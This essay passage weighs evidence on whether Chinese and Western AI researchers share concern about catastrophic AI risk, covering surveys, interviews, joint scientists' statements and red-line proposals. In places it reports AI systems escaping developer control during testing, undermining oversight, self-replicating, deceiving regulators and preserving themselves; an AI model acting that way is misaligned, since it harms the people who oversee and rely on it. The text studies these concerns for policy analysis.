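Suppose Wen, the hypothetical speech researcher, earned her first degree in Shanghai, moved to Toronto for a doctorate and has worked in Seattle for ten years. Her answers would count under Asia, although her employer, her colleagues and most of the news she reads are North American. An engineer who studied in Ohio and now runs a laboratory in Shenzhen would count under North America.

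The region where a researcher took their first degree may reflect early influences, such as the attitudes to technology they grew up with. It is a poor guide to what the Chinese government hears from its own scientists, because most of them work in China now.

"Asia" also combines China with India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries. Suppose 60 of every 100 Asian-educated respondents had studied in China. For the group's median to be 10 per cent, about 50 of the 100 must have answered 10 per cent or more. If all 40 who had studied elsewhere in Asia did so, only 10 of the 60 who had studied in China, or one in six, needed to. There is no reason to think the split is so extreme, but the regional median isn't enough to rule it out.

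The survey also samples only researchers who have published at six leading international venues, and its questions are in English. This excludes researchers in China who publish only in Chinese or whose companies don't let them publish. Those who are invited have probably had more contact with Western debates about AI risk than their colleagues, which could make them more worried than is typical, or at least more familiar with the arguments.

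Differences in payment may also have affected who replied. In a pilot, Grace and colleagues found that people offered $50 were substantially more likely to reply, so they offered it to everyone. But their payment service couldn't pay people in some countries, and respondents there could only have the money donated to charity. That may be one reason why people with an undergraduate degree from Asia replied at a somewhat lower rate than average. Respondents who couldn't be paid directly may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

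AI Impacts could give a better breakdown by grouping respondents according to where they worked when they published, at least for countries with enough of them. This would not be hard, because conference papers normally list the authors' institutions and AI Impacts already goes through the papers to find email addresses.

### Reports of Chinese scepticism

Interviews give a different impression from the ESPAI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, until progress no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But participants who knew Chinese research communities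 said that scepticism about intelligence explosions was widespread there.

The international comparisons by Field and colleagues are speculative, as they acknowledge. The only person they quote on China is a professor from the country, who described how people on the social network Weibo respond when the subject comes up. The professor said that people there "don't think it's possible", then added that "they think it's years ahead". These are different opinions, and people who reply to posts on Weibo are not a sample of AI researchers. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies care about applications and want to make money. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of what their engineers believe. The professor predicted that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means", so was not obviously a sceptic.

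Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, so it is not specific to China. The clearest divide in the interviews was between types of employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. Field and colleagues counted only five companies as frontier developers, all of them Western. Comparing their interviews with the views of professors in Beijing would therefore show a gap between America and China that was partly due to the difference between companies and universities.

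In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, the median answer to the direct question was 5 per cent among respondents in both industry and academia. But "industry" there covers any company, so researchers at the few companies that build the most advanced systems could still be much more concerned.

The interviews and the ESPAI don't necessarily conflict. Someone can expect machines to match people fairly soon and still doubt that they would then improve themselves at an explosive rate. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is science fiction may also worry a lot about a terrorist using a model to design a virus. If Chinese researchers are more sceptical about intelligence explosions, that would have little effect on shared rules against biological misuse. But it could make a limit on self-improving systems hard to agree on, because many Chinese experts would see it as a burdensome response to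 a remote problem.

### What leaders say in public

Some senior Chinese scientists worry about intelligence explosions. Wasil and Durgin, who collected public statements from both countries in 2024, quote a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University warn that the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Bingxing Fang of Guangzhou University described AI systems that harm people to protect their own "right to survive". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wondered whether a future superintelligence would see people the way people see ants.

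Chinese experts discuss the same dangers as American experts, often in similar terms. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who have raised existential risks as an influential minority, though a search for worried experts can't show how large that minority is.

Comparing the tone of the two sets of quotations would also be misleading, because Wasil and Durgin searched differently for each country. For China, they gave priority to government officials and to people at leading academic institutions that advise the government. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and on statements to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress. The American set includes Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal. Legislators often choose witnesses because of what they expect them to say, so testimony about AI risk will tend to sound more alarmed than what a typical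 researcher would say.

The collection is more useful for showing which harms each side mentions besides loss of control. A group of American senators focused on foreign adversaries and terrorists who might use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Chinese official documents also covered politically unacceptable content and the worry that some countries would be left without access to the technology. These are the priorities of politicians and officials, and researchers in either country may rank the harms differently.

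Given the ESPAI and the public statements together, it is hard to argue that concern about extreme risk is limited to the West. They support a weak version of the premise that researchers in both countries share this concern, namely that some people in each country hold it, including prominent ones. It is still unknown whether the concern is common among researchers who work in China.

### Students and the public

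In one survey, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI last among the possible causes of human extinction they were given. Some of these students will go on to build AI systems, but most researchers have years of experience that students lack, which could make them either more worried or less.

The ranking is also weak evidence of how likely the students thought extinction from AI was. A student who put the chance at 5 per cent, a typical answer in the ESPAI, could still have ranked extinction last.

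Although the students ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, 60.7 per cent thought that safe AI would require cooperation between the United States and China, perhaps because they worry about accidents, crime or war. Such support could be enough for modest measures like incident notification. It is a weaker basis for a binding limit on the most powerful systems, because leaders would have to give up something valuable to reduce a risk that their most educated young people rank last.

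Even good opinion polls of the general public measure how much political support a treaty might get, not what scientists think. Finke notes that public support for limiting AI development looks plausible in countries with data, such as the United States and Britain, but that most countries have little data.

### Researchers in the rest of the world

These studies provide little information about researchers in most of the world. In its regional figures, the ESPAI groups researchers who studied in Japan, South Korea and India with those who studied in China, and it has no separate figures for Africa or Latin America. The mandate of South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control, but that is evidence of the Korean government's priorities, not of what Korean researchers believe.

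International expert panels can have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is based on 272 experts, of whom 211 stated their region. Of those 211, 79 per cent were from North America (91) or Europe (76). Only 17 were from Asia, 15 from Oceania, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. With so few African experts, one person changing their mind about a risk would move the continent's result by 50 percentage points.

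Almost all of these experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, whereas the ESPAI invites anyone who has published at certain venues, including people who have never thought about AI risk. If the panel were more worried than Chinese AI researchers, it would be unclear whether this was due to their nationality or their work on AI risk.

The views of researchers in Nairobi or São Paulo may not matter much for a deal between Washington and Beijing, but they probably do for a worldwide agreement. Governments in countries like Kenya and Brazil would want to hear from their own experts, who might care more about job losses, discrimination or access to the technology than about extinction. Two or three people on a panel are too few to show whether those experts do.

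### Translation

It is fairly safe to compare groups' answers when they all read the same wording, even if the wording affects their answers, but not when they read the question in different languages. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security". A researcher in Beijing who is asked whether *anquan* research on AI deserves more priority could be thinking of hackers or banned political content, while one in Boston who is asked about "safety" thinks of systems that deceive their users. Both might say yes, and the survey would count them as agreeing even though they meant different things.

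Defining AI safety in a survey helps only if the definition is narrow. The questionnaire behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving "in accordance with the operator's intentions". This definition could cover a company's work on training its chatbot to refuse political questions, since the company is the operator and intends the refusals.

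Translation also affects studies of public statements. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added others, including the terms for existential risk and alignment, which closely match the English ones. This is a sensible way to find people who take part in the same debate as Western researchers, but it can miss scholars who describe the same dangers in other words. Chinese experts may then look less concerned, or more similar to their Western colleagues, than they are. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the statements that had no English version, so readers who don't know Chinese have to trust one person's choice of words.

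Questions that refer to a familiar event may be easier to translate than questions about the "disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of researchers at computational linguistics conferences, in which 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. People in Beijing and Boston probably have similar ideas about how bad a nuclear war would be, so if their answers to this question differed, translation would be a less likely explanation.

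### What people feel free to say

Researchers may also hold back what they think. In 2023, 73 per cent of ESPAI respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This is an awkward question for someone at a Chinese state university to answer for a Californian organisation, even with a promise of anonymity. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese standard under which AI services should suspend users who enter "illegal, unhealthy information" three times in a row or five times in a day. Such rules give people some reason to be careful about what they type.

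Loss of control is probably a safer subject than surveillance in China, since Xi himself has said that AI must remain under human control. Censorship may therefore shift survey answers from surveillance towards loss of control without reducing the overall level of concern. A comparison with the United States would then overstate how far the two countries' researchers agree about extreme risk, although one might expect censorship to make them seem further apart.

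Western researchers also face pressure, though it is milder. One interviewee in Field and colleagues' study said that academics who raise intelligence explosions risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought a department could lose its funding for discussing them. Researchers at frontier companies said their leaders encouraged these discussions. That makes it easier for staff to express concern, but more sceptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate how powerful their systems will become. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers in Palisade's video interviews, suggested that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

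A list experiment lets survey researchers estimate how many people agree with a sensitive statement without asking anyone to reveal whether they do. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My government's use of AI worries me." If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, then about 40 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs a large sample because the difference between two averages is noisy. With 500 people in each half, the estimate of 40 per cent could easily be off by about 12 points. Still, if researchers in China gave much the same answers this way as when asked directly, there would be less reason to worry that fear of the state had distorted the rest of the survey.

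## What joint statements by scientists show

Without a survey that directly compares Chinese and American researchers, people who want to show that the two sides agree usually point to statements signed by scientists from both. Anyone can read the signatories' names and the exact wording, which is an advantage over surveys. But the organisers are trying to persuade governments, and they don't choose signatories to measure opinion.

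### What a signature is evidence of

A signature shows that someone was willing to put their name to a statement's wording, but not how strongly they agree or how many others read it and declined to sign. AI Impacts has a similar problem with researchers who don't reply to its surveys, but it can report how many it invited, which organisers of open letters rarely do.

A partial exception is the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Tsinghua AIR, the Beijing institute whose head helped convene it, reports that more than 20 experts attended the meeting near Oxford in October 2023 and that some of them signed a joint statement. The statement has 19 signatories, so it seems that at least two attendees did not sign. They may have disagreed with the text, or their employers may not have let them sign.

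A signature doesn't commit the signatory's employer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes below its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (an appeal about AI and the life sciences) that affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement".

What we can infer about signatories' views also depends on a statement's wording. In 2023 hundreds of people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wen, the invented speech researcher who puts the chance of an extreme outcome at 5 per cent and ranks it sixth among AI's problems, could sign that in good conscience, and so could someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent and wants every data centre closed.

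The Center for AI Safety intended its statement to make it easier for people to voice concerns about AI risk, rather than to measure expert opinion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts share these concerns, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else knows it. A statement can achieve this even if its signatories are unrepresentative. For example, an academic who fears looking like a crackpot can see that famous colleagues have already voiced the same concerns.

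Drafters also have a reason to remove anything that would put off signatories. AIR Net has members in China, Britain, Germany, Brazil, Russia and several other countries. Its 2025 statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance*, calls on researchers to keep a "cautious, critical spirit" and to report ethical risks promptly. Hardly anyone would refuse to sign that, so it is weak evidence of what the members believe. It also contains no demand that a government could reject.

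### The same few names

The first four IDAIS statements carry 107 signatures from 58 people, according to IDAIS's published lists. Seven people signed all four: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the first meeting. Heide runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series and began as a project of Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI. Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, is the only one of the seven who isn't a convener or an organiser.

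Many of these people also appear in other documents and groups. The *International AI Safety Report* lists Russell, Yao, Zhang and Yi Zeng among its contributors. Yao and Zeng signed the NTI appeal, as did Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and signed the 2025 IDAIS statement. Eight IDAIS signatories belong to AIR Net. One of them is Tse, under his Mandarin name, Minxi Xie, so anyone who compared the two lists by spelling would count him twice. A minister who read all these documents might think that separate groups of scientists had reached the same view, although the groups partly overlap.

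This matters most for China, where there is little survey evidence. Judging by their listed employers, 25 of the 58 IDAIS signatories are based there. If only one in ten of the authors AI Impacts invited in 2024 worked in China, 25 people would equal little more than 1 per cent of the invited authors there. Some of the 25 also aren't AI researchers; Fu Ying, for example, is a former diplomat.

On the other hand, the 25 are unusually senior. They include the founder of the developer Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research and two staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps set standards. They are therefore weak evidence of what the typical Chinese researcher believes, but fairly good evidence of what a prominent one can say in public and still keep a senior post.

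### What the dialogues asked for

The Oxford statement of 2023 already contained strong demands. Its 19 signatories, four of whom worked in China and six in the United States, wanted governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits and make developers register models above a certain level of capability. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted a system and all its copies to be shut down immediately if it crossed "clear red lines", but they didn't say where those lines should be.

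The English and Chinese texts that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published differ slightly. In the English text, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in the Chinese text they believe that it *will*. The English text says developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross the red lines, while the Chinese text says they *must* do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licensing system. These differences may only be loose translation, but people who read different versions before signing agreed to slightly different statements.

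The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, filled in the red lines. Chinese institutions supplied 13 of the 24 signatories and American ones only four. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- take actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence;
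- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The signatories proposed to enforce this through trade. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met common standards.

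Some of the lines are weaker than they look. "Unduly" allows almost any amount of power that someone considers due. The line on self-improvement has a bigger gap, because it forbids only improvement without human approval and assistance. A company could comply while handing most of its research to AI systems, as long as managers approved each step, and many people expect an intelligence explosion to begin in roughly this way.

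In Venice in September 2024, the group turned to how states could enforce such rules. Gardels prints the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration. Governments would also set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the design keeps the probability of harm low. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

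The signatories also wanted research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. This statement is the most useful of the IDAIS texts for anyone drafting a treaty, because it deals with the problem that a government might believe in the danger and still not trust its rival. The Oxford signatories had wanted a third of research spending as a minimum commitment, but here it became a target that a set of global funds should "eventually" reach.

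Gardels argues that only "disinterested scientists" have the moral weight to restrain the companies and governments that are racing ahead. This doesn't quite describe the 32 people who signed in Venice. Twelve were from China, including Zhipu AI's chief scientist, and the rest included an Anthropic researcher and a former president of Ireland. (The 12 include Ya-Qin Zhang, whom one copy of the list omits but IDAIS marks as a signatory elsewhere.)

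The main change at the July 2025 Shanghai meeting was the signatories' claim that some existing AI systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on a conference held in Shanghai that week, points out that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations, globally verifiable red lines with an international body to coordinate verification, and research into systems that are safe by design.

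Concordia AI also sees the meeting as a sign of "growing consensus" among leading experts. Its own chief executive signed the statement, and 21 of the 32 signatories had signed at least one earlier statement. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence that these experts had become more alarmed than that more experts agreed with them.

### From red lines to a common threat

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") gives the statement in both languages. The signatories asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. They expected people with minimal capacity to gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year.

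This text covers far fewer dangers than the Beijing red lines. It omits self-replication, power-seeking and deception, and mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. It also doesn't use the phrase "red lines". The threat it describes comes from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, so a government can endorse the whole text without accepting any limit on its own use of AI in cyberattacks.

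The London text also drops the demand, made in Beijing two years earlier, that no AI system be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack by itself. The signatories accepted that some frontier systems could already do offensive work that used to take specialists weeks, and focused instead on who gets access to those systems and when. That is a sensible response, but it concedes that the world is close to, or already past, one of the original lines.

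The London statement covers a narrower subject but is much more precise. Under its proposals, governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. Developers would check the identity of users of the most dangerous models and give trusted defenders access first, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Governments would require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders. Officials could start work on any of these measures immediately, unlike a ban on seeking undue power.

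The signatories named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility for coordination, but asked for less coordination than the Beijing text, which had called for an international audit. Each leading country would now test models for itself. The main commitment also differs between the English and Chinese versions. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which a government could do alone. In the official Chinese translation, they commit to working together on prevention. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English news item, describes the efforts as "coordinated". Near the end, the English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese text puts the figures at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

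The London statement is narrower and more precise than the red lines. That probably makes it a better starting point for governments that want something both sides can accept, since neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to have these tools. But it is poor evidence that Chinese and Western scientists agree on limits to AI systems that act on their own, and the AI break-ins of 2026 don't fit its description of a malicious user at all.

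### Other statements

Researchers find it easier to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates a document from a first meeting in Singapore in April 2025. It lists the research problems that participants consider most urgent, to attract public and private money for them. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can support it, because good research would show whether that's right. Someone's support therefore reveals little about how worried they are.

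The Global Call for AI Red Lines, of September 2025, asks for much more: an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. Three non-profits organised it, and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations. The encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* quotes her urging governments to "define what AI should never be allowed to do". The Beijing signatories had tried to define this themselves 18 months earlier. Leaving the definition to governments makes it easier for people to sign, because those with different concerns, such as deepfakes or self-replication, can each imagine their own list.

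The 2025 statement against superintelligence makes a clearer demand, calling for a ban that would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in." The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures. With a total that large, most signers must not be AI researchers, so it is better evidence of public support than of expert opinion.

Under this proposal, the ban would stay in place as long as experts disagreed. AI Impacts' respondents differ widely on the chance of catastrophe, so the condition of scientific consensus would be far from met. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 repeats both conditions almost word for word.

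| Statement | Date | Main request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Leading figures from China, the US and elsewhere |
| IDAIS, Oxford | October 2023 | Register and audit powerful models | 19, with 4 from China and 6 from the US |
| IDAIS, Beijing | March 2024 | Enforce five red lines | 24, with 13 from China and 4 from the US |
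| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | Create an international body, safety cases and verification | 32, with 12 from China and at least 6 from the US |
| Singapore Consensus | April 2025 | Fund shared research priorities | Researchers from China, the US and elsewhere |
| IDAIS, Shanghai | July 2025 | Agree on verifiable red lines | 32, with 15 from China and at least 6 from the US |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 | Worldwide, including China, the US, Brazil and Nigeria |
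| Statement on Superintelligence | 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence for now | 134,015, open to the public |
| IDAIS, London | April 2026 | Treat cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat | Includes Yao and Zhang (China), Russell (US) and Bengio (Canada) |

The IDAIS figures are based on the institution listed beside each name. Statements with more signatories are generally less specific, and the detailed proposals come from a few dozen people who met in person for several days.

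In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent such employees. The signatories chose themselves, but a company's headcount gives a rough idea of how many colleagues could have signed and didn't.

In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Writing a paper together is a stronger sign of agreement than signing a letter, because co-authors have to answer for the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The co-authors also included both critics of the companies and senior people inside them. But the four best-known authors work in Canada and the United States, so their agreement doesn't show what Chinese researchers think.

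### Whether governments took up any of it

An obvious objection to all these statements is that signers risk little. A professor who signs a call for compulsory audits won't be audited. Executives have more at stake. The head of Zhipu AI, for example, was asking for rules that would burden his own company, but he too could sign knowing that nothing would automatically follow.

If the statements influence governments, some of their requests should appear in later government documents. A resemblance isn't enough to show influence, since officials may have had the same idea first. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry initiative that supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The proposal resembles those in IDAIS statements, but it dates from October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting.

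The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, is a better candidate for a policy influenced by scientists' statements. It proposes shared safety-testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise, and the Venice signatories had asked for mutual recognition of safety frameworks ten months earlier. It also proposes a global framework for sharing information about threats, but the IDAIS scientists asked for this later, in London in 2026, so on that point they may have been following the officials. Concordia AI notes that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government.

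China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to leading Chinese experts, and an official has since confirmed that it had government support. The Oxford signatories had called for a global network of such institutions, but Britain and the United States had already founded theirs, and wanting an equivalent would have been enough reason for China to create the association.

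The red lines have had a more distinctive influence, though not on government documents. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites the Beijing statement in its proposal for red lines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework for managing severe risks, including self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The framework uses both red lines and early-warning indicators, and the laboratory then tested 18 models against them. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement, which also combined red lines with early-warning indicators. This suggests that a statement's ideas can spread through the institutions where its signatories work, without government action.

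Singapore is the most convincing example of a government acting on one of these requests. The head of its AI safety institute and a senior official of its media and technology regulator both signed the September 2024 Venice statement, which called for global research on AI safety. Seven months later, Singapore hosted the meeting that produced the first Singapore Consensus. It may already have been planning the meeting, but in this case the timing, subject and people all match. The request was also one of the least demanding in the Venice statement, since it didn't require anyone to stop building AI or let a rival inspect a data centre. Singapore also isn't one of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

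## Where AI experts disagree, and how much it matters

Joint statements leave out researchers who would refuse to sign, some of whom are as eminent as the signatories. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1 per cent. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio.

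Experts disagree about what AI systems can do, how likely extreme harm is, which harms come first, and what governments should do. An expert can expect very capable systems soon and still think they will be easy to control. Another can put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and still want compulsory audits, because audits would also catch ordinary failures.

### The sceptics' case

LeCun mainly doubts that language models, which learn by predicting text, can reach human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what a small child learns about the physical world by watching and touching things, and that a system without this knowledge can't plan as well as a person. He expects human-level AI to need a different design. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, so engineers could choose such a system's goals and limits. If someone built that different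 design, only this second argument would still be a reason for less concern.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an argument that depends less on how good the models get. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. It separates inventing a method from the slower work of building products with it and getting organisations to change how they operate. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people, which would give society time to find and fix failures.

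They object that loss-of-control scenarios depend on somebody giving a system great power before it has proved reliable in smaller jobs. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse than restrict who may have powerful models, since restrictions may fail and would concentrate power in a few companies. They also reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy, because there is no record of similar events or tested theory from which to estimate them. If they are right about that, the ESPAI's 10 per cent median is a measure of researchers' concern but very weak evidence of how large the risk is.

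### How the case looks in 2026

Events have weakened some of these arguments more than others. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 described AI systems that could do one- or two-hour software tasks, and several named 40-hour tasks as a sign that automated AI research was close. They were referring to a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks can reliably measure.

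This is strong evidence against the prediction that language models would stall at short tasks, but weaker evidence against LeCun's view, because software suits these models unusually well. Running a program shows whether it works. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

Staff at AI companies told Field and colleagues that they had seen earlier objections fail. One said that the arguments people made two and four years earlier "just turned out to be false". But participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies, and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". So the views held in companies and universities may partly reflect who joins them.

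The AI break-ins of 2026 are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology". Slow adoption by hospitals and railways doesn't protect anyone from a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer also expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, where the public wouldn't see them fail. However, ordinary security engineering can fix faults like bad isolation, and that remedy roughly fits the "normal technology" view.

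The two camps agree more on policy than on forecasts. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years. They still disagreed about how soon very powerful AI was likely to arrive, but they agreed that it would not be a normal technology if it came soon, that audits and reporting are useful, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

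### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Other critics object to the attention given to extinction risk. They argue that governments have limited time and money, that stories about extinction make companies' products sound powerful, and that people are already suffering from fraud, biased decisions and surveillance. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues take this view in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They contrast the 3 per cent of researchers who named existential risk with the prominence of that risk in the media and policy. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

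Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about AI catastrophe displaces worry about AI's immediate harms (*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, 2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. The critics' argument still has force for regulators, though, because a regulator with ten inspectors, unlike a member of the public, has to divide limited resources between the two.

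Concern about extreme risk isn't obviously confined to elites either. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more damaging than AI experts did.

Some measures also serve both causes. A duty to report serious incidents would cover both a biased hiring system and an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The two sides would only have to disagree over measures such as a cap on computing power, which does little for people refused loans by a biased system.

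### What 272 specialists agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's answers between rounds. In September 2025, the panel gave ratings and reasons. In October and again in November, each member saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. Anonymity should make experts less likely to defer to famous colleagues. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

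The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and included toxic content, loss of privacy, unemployment, weapons, and AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. They did this once assuming that current practice continues and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | With pragmatic precautions |
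|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practice, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimated chance of at least 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap a lot, and the researchers warn against combining these estimates into an overall chance. If the 18 were independent and each stood at exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. "Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or something like the global collapse of democracy, so much of the probability could lie on outcomes far short of extreme risk.

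The panel agreed most about who is vulnerable and who is responsible for acting. Experts rated users and the general public as most vulnerable, and governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models as most responsible. For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90 per cent of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a further condition on how many experts chose the median itself.

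No such test was applied to the severity of the risks, because experts gave probabilities instead of single ratings. The averages in the table are therefore not a consensus. Experts gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, and they disagreed most about risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

The experts also disagreed on priorities. The five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means almost nothing. When each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5 per cent.

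The panel leaned towards AI risk specialists and towards North America and Europe, and some members had nominated themselves. A more balanced panel might well have answered differently. Experts from a country where the state directs companies more closely might divide responsibility between the state and companies differently.

The Delphi researchers also didn't ask which precautions would work. Field and colleagues asked about remedies, and their interviewees disagreed about red lines for automated AI research, though almost all favoured more transparency. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to mark. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may be a poor indicator of whether AI has begun to improve itself. This is a problem for the IDAIS proposals even among people who share the signatories' fears.

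### Ignorance or selection

In his 2025 survey, Field asked 111 people, mostly academics, about their beliefs and how well they knew certain terms. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and thought talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent that tries to preserve itself.

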